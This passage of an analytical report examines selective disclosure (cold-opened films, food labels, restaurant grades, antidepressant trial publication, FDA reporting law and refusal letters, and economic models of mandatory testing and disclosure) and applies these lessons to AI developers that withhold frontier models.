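The practice spread over the same period. Among films with known budgets, studios cold opened 6% in the first six years and 18% in the last four. Brown and colleagues think that studios noticed how little moviegoers punished them for it, and learned this faster than moviegoers learned to be wary. They admit there may be other explanations, but a studio sees the accounts for every film it withholds from critics, while a moviegoer who sees one bad film may not connect it with the missing reviews.

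They attribute the mistake to people stopping their reasoning after different numbers of steps. Someone who never thinks about the studio's motives expects a cold-opened film to be average, or 50 on a scale of 100. Someone who goes one step further realizes that studios can hide anything below 50 from such people, and so expects 25. A third person who thinks everyone else is evenly split between these two views would conclude that studios can hide anything below 37.5, and so would expect 18.75.

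The third person reasons furthest but still doesn't rate a withheld film at zero, and is right not to. As long as some of the audience is naive, studios have reason to hide mediocre films as well as terrible ones. Outsiders who assume the worst about every silent seller are in effect assuming that everyone else does too.

Many moviegoers probably don't know whether critics have seen a film, so some of what looks like poor reasoning may be people not noticing that the studio withheld it.

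More recent data suggest that the timing of reviews is still informative. For *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?*, Follows collected 175,902 reviews of 10,766 films released since 2000. According to Lago's (2026) summary in *film review embargoes correlate with movie quality*, studios tend to let critics publish earlier when the reviews are good, and only around the release date for the worst films. These results show that delay is a bad sign, but not whether audiences treat it as one.

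### Salad dressing

Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, food companies could choose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings. Every low-fat dressing already had a label, but most of the fattier ones didn't. Unraveling had begun with the best products but stopped partway, and the unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content.

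After the law took effect, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, but this doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive about missing labels. If they had correctly assumed that unlabeled dressings averaged 12 grams of fat per serving, a dressing with 18 grams would still have lost customers once it had a label, and one with 6 grams would have gained some. To show that shoppers had underestimated the fat in unlabeled dressings, one would need to know that those dressings lost sales as a group once they were labeled.

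The result does count against complete unraveling. Labels are cheap to print and customers can believe what they say, so the makers of moderately fatty dressings should have wanted to show that theirs weren't the fattiest. They may have left the fat content off because fat also makes dressing taste good, and some customers would have taken a low number as a sign of poor taste.

### Clean restaurants that decline a grade

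In Maricopa County, Arizona, inspectors visit each restaurant unannounced about twice a year. Since October 2011, they have begun by asking the manager whether the restaurant wants a letter grade. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade online, and if not, it posts "not participating". Either way, it publishes every violation, so a diner can work out the missing grade with one more click and some arithmetic.

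*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 inspections under this system. Restaurants took a grade in only 58% of them. The rate was 66% when the restaurant earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D, so restaurants that declined a grade had earned lower ones on average than those that took it.

Declining was only mildly bad news, however, since 49% of the restaurants that declined would have earned an A. The published rates imply that a diner who saw "not participating" should have lowered their estimate of the chance of an A from about 61% to 49%, and raised their estimate of the chance of a C or D from about 7% to 11%. A diner who assumed the worst grade would nearly always have been wrong.

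The most surprising result is that the cleanest restaurants were less likely to accept an A. An A allows up to three minor violations, and restaurants with no violations accepted the grade 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the other A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues attribute the gap to countersignalling, in which the best stay silent because other evidence will show their quality. Here that evidence was on the review site Yelp, where 46% of the A restaurants that declined a grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 22.5% of those that accepted one.

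Countersignalling is a reasonable explanation, because popularity made little difference to whether a B restaurant took the grade. If managers of busy A restaurants were out or didn't want to think about the grade, popular B restaurants, whose managers were just as busy, should also have taken it less often. The same is true if popular restaurants saw less need for a grade because diners already knew them. However, the gap of 7 points among A restaurants is much smaller than the gap of 17 points between As and Bs.

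The data show what restaurants did, but nobody asked diners how they interpreted "not participating". The study is therefore good evidence that silence can hide quality, but a poor guide to whether customers understand this.

It also hints that press attention encouraged disclosure. Restaurants inspected in the first three months of the system, when local newspapers were covering it, were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to disclose at their latest inspection, so the habit seems to have continued after the coverage ended.

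### Companies with bad news

Managers seem to find it worthwhile to withhold bad news even from investors, who should be a harder audience to fool because they have money at stake and companies report to them every quarter.

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers release good news immediately but hold back bad news until there is too much to hide, share prices should react more strongly to the bad news. They found that prices did fall more on bad news than they rose on good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

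Researchers can't normally see what a manager is hiding, so *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* uses data on short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls. It treats unusually heavy short selling as a sign of bad news inside the company. Companies with more of this short selling disclosed less bad news, both in earnings guidance and in the reports that US companies file about important events. The pattern was weaker where companies ran a higher risk of lawsuits, and stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price.

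Neither result shows that investors are naive. Investors who correctly discount a company for its silence will still be surprised when they learn exactly what it withheld, just as shoppers can be with salad dressing. Using short sellers as a measure even assumes that some investors have worked out the bad news before the company announces it.

### Companies with something to protect

Companies also hide information that would help their competitors. Boone and colleagues found in 2016 that companies with large capital projects were more likely to redact their important contracts. Companies that sell mostly to a few big customers have a similar reason for secrecy, because a competitor who learns who those customers are can try to win them away.

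When a project is large, managers are more likely to know something investors don't, which should lead to more disclosure, but that knowledge is also more valuable to competitors, which should lead to less. An invented example combines the two reasons for silence from the earlier models. Suppose that as projects grow, the chance that managers have something to report rises from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, while the cost of reporting it rises from 12.5 to 25, 37.5 and 50. The share of companies that disclose then rises from 10% to 16% before falling to 15% and then to zero.

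Real companies follow roughly this pattern. Voluntary forecasts become more common as capital spending rises from low to moderate, level off, and become much rarer among the companies that spend the most. An investor who treated every missing forecast as a sign of weakness would misjudge the biggest spenders in particular, because they have the most to protect.

Leading AI developers resemble the big spenders. They are building enormous data centers, their methods are valuable, and their few serious competitors are all watching. So when one of them withholds information about a model, protective secrecy deserves more weight as an explanation than it would for a maker of salad dressing. But a company with a failed project can also claim commercial secrecy, and observers can't tell from the size of its budget whether it is protecting valuable methods or hiding a failure.

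### Which AI audiences are naive

Ordinary chatbot users are most like moviegoers. Most pay little attention to what a developer has left unpublished, and they rarely find out whether it mattered. But unlike an unreviewed film, a withheld model isn't available to buy. The nearest equivalent of a cold opening is a release without a system card, such as xAI's launch of Grok 4 in 2025.

The comparison with films holds only for hazards, since customers soon discover a new model's ordinary weaknesses. A disappointed filmgoer at least knows that the film was bad, but someone who wrongly took a developer's silence about biological risks as reassurance may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it only after a disaster.

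Investors are closer to the experienced players in a laboratory. They have had decades of practice interpreting what companies leave out of their accounts, but much less with frontier models, and the fall in Meta's shares over Avocado suggests that they hadn't assumed the worst beforehand. Their experience could even mislead them. In most industries a company that won't show its product is in trouble, but an investor who applied that rule to Anthropic in April 2026 would have misread Mythos Preview.

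Competing laboratories should be the best at interpreting a decision to withhold a model, because they know from their own work why a company might do so and what it costs to serve a model. Yet OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing an exaggerated rumor about Anthropic. A laboratory that fears falling behind may prefer to overestimate a silent competitor and waste some computing power rather than underestimate it and risk losing the lead.

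Government testers don't have to infer much about models they have tested themselves, such as Mythos Preview and Astra. But when a developer hasn't told them that a model exists, they have to guess like other audiences.

Trusting audience members make silence more attractive to a developer, even when the rest of the audience is alert. Suppose that disclosure is free, that a fifth of the audience is naive and always assumes a silent seller is average, and that everyone else correctly works out which sellers stay silent. Sellers with quality below about 17 then stay silent, and the audience values them at about 17 on average, twice their average quality. If half of the audience is naive, the cutoff rises to 33. A developer that earns much of its money from naive customers can therefore benefit from silence even if professionals see through it.

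### Why the comparison is loose

The biggest difference is probably that outsiders have had little practice judging withheld models. American studios cold opened 163 films in ten years, and moviegoers still seemed to overrate such films at the end of the decade. Outsiders can name only a handful of withheld frontier models, and they have learned how good only some of them were. These cases also conflict, since Behemoth suggests that withholding means failure and Mythos Preview suggests that it means power.

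AI models are also harder to rank than dressings or kitchens. Fat content and hygiene violations are easy to measure, and Brown and colleagues could check their results against critics' scores and viewers' ratings. An audience that correctly infers a withheld model is strong may still be wrong to think it dangerous. A study that measured only one of these beliefs would miss any error in the other.

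The third difference may make AI audiences better informed than the experiments suggest. Reporters can get information from a developer's employees, which is how outsiders learned of Avocado's test results, while players in a laboratory can't contact the sender's colleagues.

This help is uneven, since reporters choose stories that interest them and sources have their own reasons to talk. The Maricopa case also suggests that public information has little effect unless people look at it. The county published every violation in every kitchen, one click away, and 42% of inspections still ended without a grade. A figure on page 150 of a risk report is also public, but it may go unread.

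## What drug trials show about silence and reporting laws

Drug development is a rare case in which outsiders can compare what a company has published with everything it knows. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including any it never publishes, and researchers can sometimes obtain the agency's reviews. Drugs are also a closer comparison to frontier models than films or salad dressings, since drugs can seriously harm people and many never reach the market.

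### Trials that doctors never saw

For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients in total. They then searched medical journals for each trial. Most of the counts in this table come from NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

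| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. The drugs also seemed more effective than they were. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, the average effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in all those submitted to the FDA.

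Doctors could have learned a lot from knowing which trials were unpublished. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had negative or questionable results. Knowing that a trial was unpublished should therefore have raised a doctor's estimate of the probability of a disappointing result from 49% to 96%. This is far stronger evidence than a Maricopa County restaurant's refusal of a hygiene grade.

Journals may share the blame for unpublished trials, because they can reject dull results. But at least one leading journal was willing to publish negative results. The editor of the New England Journal of Medicine said that a third of the trials it published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*.

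Companies could stay silent without raising suspicion mainly because doctors often didn't know that a trial had taken place. In Dye's model, buyers likewise can't be sure whether a seller has anything to disclose. A public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, already existed, but many companies didn't register every trial there. According to Medical News Today, Kay Dickersin, who directed a center for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins University, said in 2008 that the average person had no idea the registry was incomplete. Someone who searched it and found no trial could easily have concluded that none had taken place.

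Discounting every drug's published results equally would not have helped doctors much either, because the drugs differed so widely. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials had published results, but 67% of the bupropion trials had none. In the FDA's data, fluoxetine's effect was 10% smaller than the published figure, and nefazodone's was 41% smaller. A doctor who marked down both drugs by 25% would have underestimated fluoxetine's effect and overestimated nefazodone's. Fluoxetine's maker could not easily profit from the drug's better record, because it could show doctors its trials but couldn't prove that there were no others.

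A complete list of trials, even without results, would have corrected much of the error. If doctors had known about all 74 trials and counted every unpublished one as a failure, they would have put the share of positive trials at 48 out of 74, or 65%. That is about two thirds of the way from the misleading 94% to the true 51%. The rest of the error came from the 11 disappointing trials that journals presented as positive. To spot those, a reader needs to know what the researchers planned to measure before they saw the data. Partly for this reason, 12 journals had agreed by 2008 to accept only trials registered before they began.

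Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with only about a tenth of the negative trials for the older drugs. They also overstated the average effect by half as much as before. Registration and the new reporting law probably contributed to the improvement, and embarrassment over the first study may have too.

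### Paroxetine in adolescents

Publication can also hide a bad result. In the 1990s the company that became GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant paroxetine in Study 329, a trial of 275 adolescents. Neither main measure showed that the drug worked better than a placebo. An internal document from 1998 recommended managing the release of the data to limit commercial damage. The 2001 journal article emphasized other measures and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents.

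In 2015 a separate team reanalyzed the trial from the company's own records and published the results as *Restoring Study 329*. The team found that paroxetine was no better than placebo and that patients who took it had more suicidal thoughts and behavior. Earlier readers had missed this harm partly because of the wording. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* explains that researchers on antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts and even suicide attempts under labels such as "emotional lability" or "hospital admission". A reader could therefore have checked every number in a table of side effects without learning that patients had become suicidal.

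New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for hiding evidence about paroxetine in young people. In the settlement, the company agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

### The law of 2007

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) required many trials to be registered and their results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The government took another decade to write rules clarifying which trials the law covered, so the first trials under those rules did not have to report until January 2018.

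DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

The missing results were not necessarily all bad. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors such as universities and hospitals. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports a similar gap for French trials. Registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed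 in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones. Public researchers usually have no product to protect. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities than the lack of any career reward for posting a failed trial's results.

What a missing report means therefore depends on who failed to file it. Large drug companies have staff to handle such paperwork, and most company trials that reported did so around the deadline. But a company's overdue trial was more likely than anyone else's to stay unreported. One would expect this if companies file routinely and skip only the reports they have a reason to skip. The study didn't examine the trrials' results, though, and some of the overdue companies may have gone out of business.

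Sponsors can also ask for a time-limited certificate of delay, which extends the deadline while a drug, or a new use for an existing one, awaits approval. These certificates covered 666 trials, about 14% of those that would otherwise have been due. Companies can therefore legally keep results private for longest when nobody can buy the drug, which is also when outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about it.

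### Enforcement without fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor that doesn't report. The maximum is now $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record that the agency had fined anyone.

The FDA has mostly sent letters. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, only eight of which led to a formal notice of noncompliance. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices still showed no fines, and the recipients were individual doctors, a foundation and smaller companies. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reported two more letters in October. When campaigners petitioned the agency to do more, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices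 but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried a broader approach, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the registry. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures differ partly because the law is so complicated that officials must search each trial's files to decide whether it applies. King & Spalding, another law firm, notes that the FDA didn't say which years it had examined.

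Either figure is better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. Some of the improvement may have come because sponsors of the older trials have had seven more years to file late. But a law with almost no penalties still seems to have made far more results public than companies and universities would have volunteered. The threat of a fine may matter less than the public list, where anyone can see which reports are overdue.

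Europe has had similar trouble. A study described in Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026) found that half of European medicine trials were violating a new transparency law. The regulator promised to act after 20 health groups complained.

Compliance is much better when the FDA orders a particular study. When it approves a drug, it often requires the company to do further research. *Study*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, reports that companies completed this research for nearly nine in ten drugs, and that the vast majority of the results became public. In these cases the agency knows which study to ask about, and the company wants to keep selling its drug.

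### What companies say about a refusal

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing its objections. Investors usually know roughly when a decision is due, so a company can't easily hide the refusal, but it can choose how much of the letter to reveal.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' press releases. The releases matched only 93 of the letters' 687 objections (14%), as RAPS reported. The rates were only slightly higher for objections about whether the drug worked (16%) or was safe (15%).

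The 14% figure makes the companies look a little worse than they were, because a letter can include minor points that few investors would care about. Their omissions about serious problems are harder to excuse. Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reports that 32 letters asked for a new trial, which can take years, and only 59% of the related press releases mentioned the request. Seven letters pointed to higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

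Investors who read these releases knew the FDA had refused the drug, so they had reason to suspect a serious problem, but they couldn't tell a drug with a fixable manufacturing fault from one that might have killed people. By the unraveling argument, the companies with fixable faults should have published their letters. They may have worried that even a mild letter would help a competitor or a lawyer.

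In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters itself, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. It then began releasing new letters soon after sending them. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of an advocacy group, says the agency paused these releases in April 2026 after action by the law firm Covington & Burling. In June another lawyer argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own regulations, as RAPS's *Expert* reports. In November the disclosures still appeared to be on hold, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

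The legal objection applies to the most useful letters, those about drugs that never reach the market, because such a letter may be the only independent account of why. If the FDA later approves a drug, the company has usually dealt with the problems, and the old letter is mostly of historical interest.

A company can also announce a true and favorable trial result and still be refused approval. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, discusses refusals that Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics received in November 2026, and compares success on a trial's main measure to a ridge that climbers mistake for the summit. Regulators may still doubt whether the trial measured the right thing, or whether one trial is enough.

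### Drugs dropped for business reasons

Companies drop many drugs before applying for approval, so there is no refusal to explain. In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues traced 640 new drugs that had reached late-stage trials, of which 344 failed. The recorded reason was lack of efficacy for 57% of the failures, safety for 17% and commercial considerations for 22%. The companies published the trial results in journals for only 40% of the failed drugs.

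A decision described as "commercial" may be purely commercial, because a company can run out of money, merge with another or find that a competitor has already taken the market. But a commercial reason can also reflect how well the drug works. If a drug works slightly less well than the best one on sale, its maker could honestly blame either the drug or the market, and blaming the market is less embarrassing. Without the results, an outsider can't tell how often this happens.

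A company can drop a product for genuine commercial reasons and still leave a hazard hidden. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, in a trial of fewer than 100 heart attack patients. Nine of those who took it died, compared with one who took a placebo. The researchers thought the difference was due to chance. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and nobody published the trial until 1993. By then doctors had prescribed similar drugs from other companies to a great many heart patients. A much larger trial had shown in 1989 that two of those drugs increased deaths. The lorcainide researchers wrote that their results might have given an early warning.

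None of this required anyone to lie. The trial was small, the deaths might have been due to chance, and the company had an ordinary reason to stop. Once it had stopped, it had little reason to publish, and the people who most needed the result were taking another company's drug.

### How competitors use the results

A failed trial can save competitors from spending money on the same dead end. *Trials and Terminations*, a 2021 paper by the economist Joshua Krieger, examined what drug companies did with their own projects after a competitor abandoned one. A competitor's exit leaves more of the market for the remaining companies, which could encourage them to continue, but it also suggests that the idea doesn't work. The second effect was stronger, and companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects when the abandoned drug was for the same disease and used the same technology.

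A company has a reason to keep quiet about failure, because announcing a bad result would save its competitors money and bring it no benefit. An investor can't conclude from the silence that the company expects to recover, because the company would also stay silent about a hopeless project that competitors were still copying.

News of progress gives competitors no reason to doubt the science, but Zhang found that it can discourage them if it comes from a strong company.

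A failed training run is the closest AI equivalent to Krieger's abandoned drugs. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so a detailed account of why Behemoth disappointed would probably have helped Meta's competitors. A hazardous model is less comparable, because evidence that a drug is toxic gives companies with similar drugs a reason to stop, while a warning about an AI model can make competitors speed up, as in Ding's model.

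### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug regulation answers several questions that outsiders have to guess at when a developer withholds a model.

| Question | Drug trials | Withheld AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders know that the test took place? | Usually, if the sponsor registered it | Often not |
| When does the company choose the main measure? | Before the trial | Sometimes after it has seen the results |
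| Who sees the unpublished results? | The regulator, once the company applies for approval | The developer and any testers it admits |
| Can the company sell the product without approval? | No | Usually |
| Can it use the product itself in the meantime? | Only in trials | Yes |

The most useful lesson for AI is probably that a list of tests helps even without all their results. In the antidepressant example, a record of which trials existed was enough to correct two thirds of the error without any unpublished results. A list of the dangerous-capability tests that a developer planned for each model would help in the same way, because readers could see which results were missing. The correction would probably be less reliable, since a drug trial takes years and has one sponsor who expects to finish it, while a developer may start and abandon many small tests in a week for trivial reasons. Listing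 only major tests of models in serious use would avoid some of this problem.

The list should also record what each test was for. Otherwise a developer could play down a test's main measure, as the article on Study 329 of paroxetine did. Capability thresholds partly serve this purpose, but developers write their own and can revise them.

Neglect can also explain silence, in AI as in drug trials. Hospitals and governments that had nothing to gain from secrecy were worse at reporting trial results than drug companies. A small AI developer that publishes no system card may likewise be too busy to write one rather than hiding something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ people to write these documents, so when one of them misses its own deadline, outsiders have more reason to wonder about the results.

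Lurie's comparison shows that companies explaining why a product is unavailable tend to leave out whatever their main audience would dislike. Drug companies understated danger because every audience they cared about disliked it. An AI developer can also gain by overstating danger, so the evidence from refusal letters doesn't show that AI developers hide the hazards behind a decision to withhold a model. A developer with investors to please might leave out high running costs or disappointing scores.

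Drugs and AI models also differ in their usual reasons for failure. Among the failed drugs Hwang studied, lack of efficacy was more than three times as common as safety problems, so when a company drops a drug, outsiders should start by assuming that it didn't work. That starting point is reasonable when a developer with a poor record withholds an AI model, but not when a leading developer withholds one that has already proved famous theorems.

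A drug company can't sell a drug without approval, however confident it is, so a drug missing from the market may be waiting for a regulator who has seen the whole file. If the regulator refuses, outsiders at least know that the company didn't make the decision. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model. Its decision is therefore better evidence of its opinion of the model than a drug's absence is of the drug company's opinion, but there is seldom an independent file to check that opinion against.

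Lorcainide stopped harming patients when its maker dropped it, but similar drugs were still a danger. When a developer withholds an AI model, both that model and similar ones can be dangerous. The developer's own staff may be using the model every day, as Anthropic's did with Model 2, and competitors may be about to release something like it without knowing what the developer found.

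## How a duty to disclose changes testing and silence

The American law on drug trials made many results public, but whether a similar duty would help with AI depends on why developers are silent. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, calls a mandate redundant when companies would disclose anyway, as they all would if unraveling were complete.

### What a duty does to each kind of silence

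Some sellers stay silent because disclosure is costly, and a duty to disclose makes them pay that cost. In the earlier example with a cost of 10, the bottom 20% of sellers stayed silent and the average seller kept 42. Under a duty, everyone discloses and the average seller keeps 40, which is 2 points less, but buyers learn exactly how bad the worst fifth are. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that when disclosure is costly, sellers already disclose more than is best for sellers and consumers combined, but less than is best for consumers alone. If the scale measures safety, though, the worst fifth are probably the products the public most needs to know about.

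Other sellers can hide bad results by staying silent, because buyers can't tell whether they have a result at all. When there was an even chance that a seller had one, buyers valued silence at 41. Under an enforced duty to disclose, only sellers without a result stay silent, so buyers pay them the average, 50. Sellers with nothing to report gain 9 points, and those with results below 41 can no longer hide them.

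A duty to disclose works only if someone can find out who has a result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that a private auditor can't certify that a company knows nothing, because the auditor can't discover hidden information. A government, however, can demand documents and compel testimony under oath.

A duty to disclose also stops companies from using silence to protect themselves from a competitor. In the earlier example based on Wagenhofer's model, the competitor attacked only companies worth more than 90. If every company had to prove its value, the competitor would attack all those worth 70 or more. The share of companies attacked would rise from 10% to 30%, and the average loss per company would rise from 5 to 15.

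When silence persists because some customers are naive, even sellers with good products may not want to end it. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that having a few customers who always assume a product is safe raises profits on both safer and less safe products. A duty to disclose gets the information published, but it helps naive customers only if they read it.

Darrough compares how much a disclosure mandate would change under different kinds of competition between two companies. If they choose how much to produce and have private information about demand, they disclose almost everything voluntarily. If they compete on price and have private information about their own costs, they seldom disclose anything when their products are close substitutes. A mandate would therefore change most in the second case, but it wouldn't necessarily do the most good there. Darrough finds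 that forced disclosure might benefit both companies and their customers when the information is about demand, but finds no such clear gain when it is about costs.

AI developers that sell similar models at a posted price per token look more like the price case, so we would expect them to say little about what a model costs to run, even though high cost is a common innocent reason for withholding one. Forcing developers to publish their costs might also reduce their efforts to cut those costs. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *What Prevents Us from Saying ‘Sorry’?*, participants who heard about a hypothetical accounting rule requiring more detail on costs reduced their investment in cost cutting by almost 2%.

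### How a duty to report can discourage testing

The main objection to disclosure duties is that a company can avoid reporting a bad result by never running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite state this as a paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985): "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

Suppose quality again runs from 0 to 100, but sellers don't know their own quality until they pay 10 for a test, and buyers can't see who has tested. Without a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so they pay that seller nothing. A seller who tests and discloses gets 50 on average, or 40 after paying for the test, so every seller tests.

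Sellers couldn't avoid this by all refusing to test. A silent seller would then get 50, but a seller who tested could disclose any result above 50 and hide anything lower. That seller would earn 62.5 on average, or 52.5 after paying for the test, and so would have a reason to test. A shared refusal could last only if the test cost at least 12.5.

If sellers must report test results, silence proves that a seller ran no test, so buyers pay 50. A seller who tests also gets 50 on average but has to pay for the test, so no seller would test, even if the test cost only 1.

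| Rule | Who tests | What silence is worth | What the average seller keeps | What buyers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Everyone | 0 | 40 | Every seller's quality |
| Duty to report results | Nobody | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| Duty to test and report | Everyone | Silence breaks the law | 40 | Every seller's quality |

Sellers do best under the duty to report alone, so an industry that supports such a duty may simply want to stop testing.

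Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also found that sellers have more reason to test when they may keep silent, but he argued that voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Only buyers might need the freedom to keep silent, to encourage useful research. In the example above, each test costs 10 and changes only the price that a seller gets, so society loses nothing when the tests stop. A test for hazards is different because its result can help defenders repair software and developers add safeguards.

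### What the objection assumes

Sellers in the example know nothing about their quality before they test. Suppose instead that each already knows whether its quality is above or below 50. Under the duty, sellers in the upper half test, because they expect 65 after the cost of testing and would get at most 50 by staying silent. Sellers in the lower half stay silent, because buyers pay silent sellers 25 and testing would bring them only 15 on average. If quality means safety, the developers with the most reason to suspect a hazard don't test for it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that when sellers start out better informed than buyers, a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure may do better.

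The sellers also have no reason to test except to persuade buyers. AI developers need coding and mathematics scores to improve their models, so a duty to publish those scores would probably not stop the testing. They have less commercial use for a test of whether a model can help make weapons. The main deterrent to running such a test may be what a bad result would oblige the developer to do, such as add safeguards or delay a launch, and a duty to report the result strengthens that deterrent.

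Buyers in the example can't see who has tested. If they could, they would value an untested product at 50 even without a duty to disclose, and again nobody would pay for a test. A public list of tests could therefore discourage testing if the law allowed developers to leave the list empty.

### Product risks and liability

Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose reduces testing without ending it, because a company that knows how risky its product is can set a better price. In an example calculated from their equations, a product costs nothing to make, and customers value it at anywhere from 0 to 200. Its expected harm to a customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A test is then worth about 1.0 per potential customer to the company under a duty, and at least 5.2 without one. The result is worth about 1.6 to the company and its customers together, so the duty prevents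 worthwhile tests only if they cost between about 1.0 and 1.6 per potential customer.

| Cost of the test per potential customer | Without a duty | With a duty to report | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Companies test | Companies test | No difference |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Companies test | No tests | No duty |
| 1.6 to 5.2 | Companies test | No tests | Duty |

In the middle row, the duty prevents tests that were worth running, while in the bottom row it prevents tests that cost more than they were worth. Polinsky and Shavell likewise conclude that either rule can be better, even when testing costs differ between companies.

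In their model, the harm falls on customers, who pay less for a product they think is risky. But much of the harm from a hazardous AI model would fall on people who never bought it. Customers might pay as much for such a model as for a safe one, so they would give the developer little reason to test, with or without a duty to disclose. Pressure to test would have to come from governments, courts or the developer's concern for its reputation.

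Whether disclosure should be mandatory or voluntary also depends on who pays for the harm. If companies are liable only when they are careless, Polinsky and Shavell's results don't change, because careful companies pay nothing. If companies must compensate every customer in full, customers no longer care about the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Full compensation would require an AI developer rich enough to pay for the worst harm its model could do.

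In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte consider products that also need a regulator's approval. A company may test too little if it isn't fully liable, and may test too much even if it is. In 2026 the same economists returned to the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks, examining observability, liability and the correlation between products' risks. Ding cites this later paper as a reason to expect a reporting duty to change which tests developers run.

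### Requiring the tests as well

The usual reply to the testing objection is that the government should require the tests too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators seldom know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

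A fixed list of required tests would go out of date faster for AI, as Anthropic's saturated tests show. A developer could run a required test with little time or effort and then report the low score as evidence of safety. The rule would need to cover how hard the developer tried, or let outsiders run the test.

Who sets the standard also matters. *Test Design* concludes that sellers who choose their own tests will mostly pick simple pass/fail ones, and that a planner could give buyers better information by making the test harder to pass. Developers now write their own capability thresholds, which are much like pass/fail tests.

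Heavier penalties for hiding results could reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who owe buyers damages if they hide an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclosed less often when the damages were larger or when discovery was more likely, probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the government shouldn't have this effect, because buyers wouldn't receive it.

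*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news leads companies to publish less good news. If the law forces companies to report bad news, silence becomes reassuring, and a company with good news has less reason to prove it. The paper still concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get companies to disclose information.

### When a required report replaces a better one

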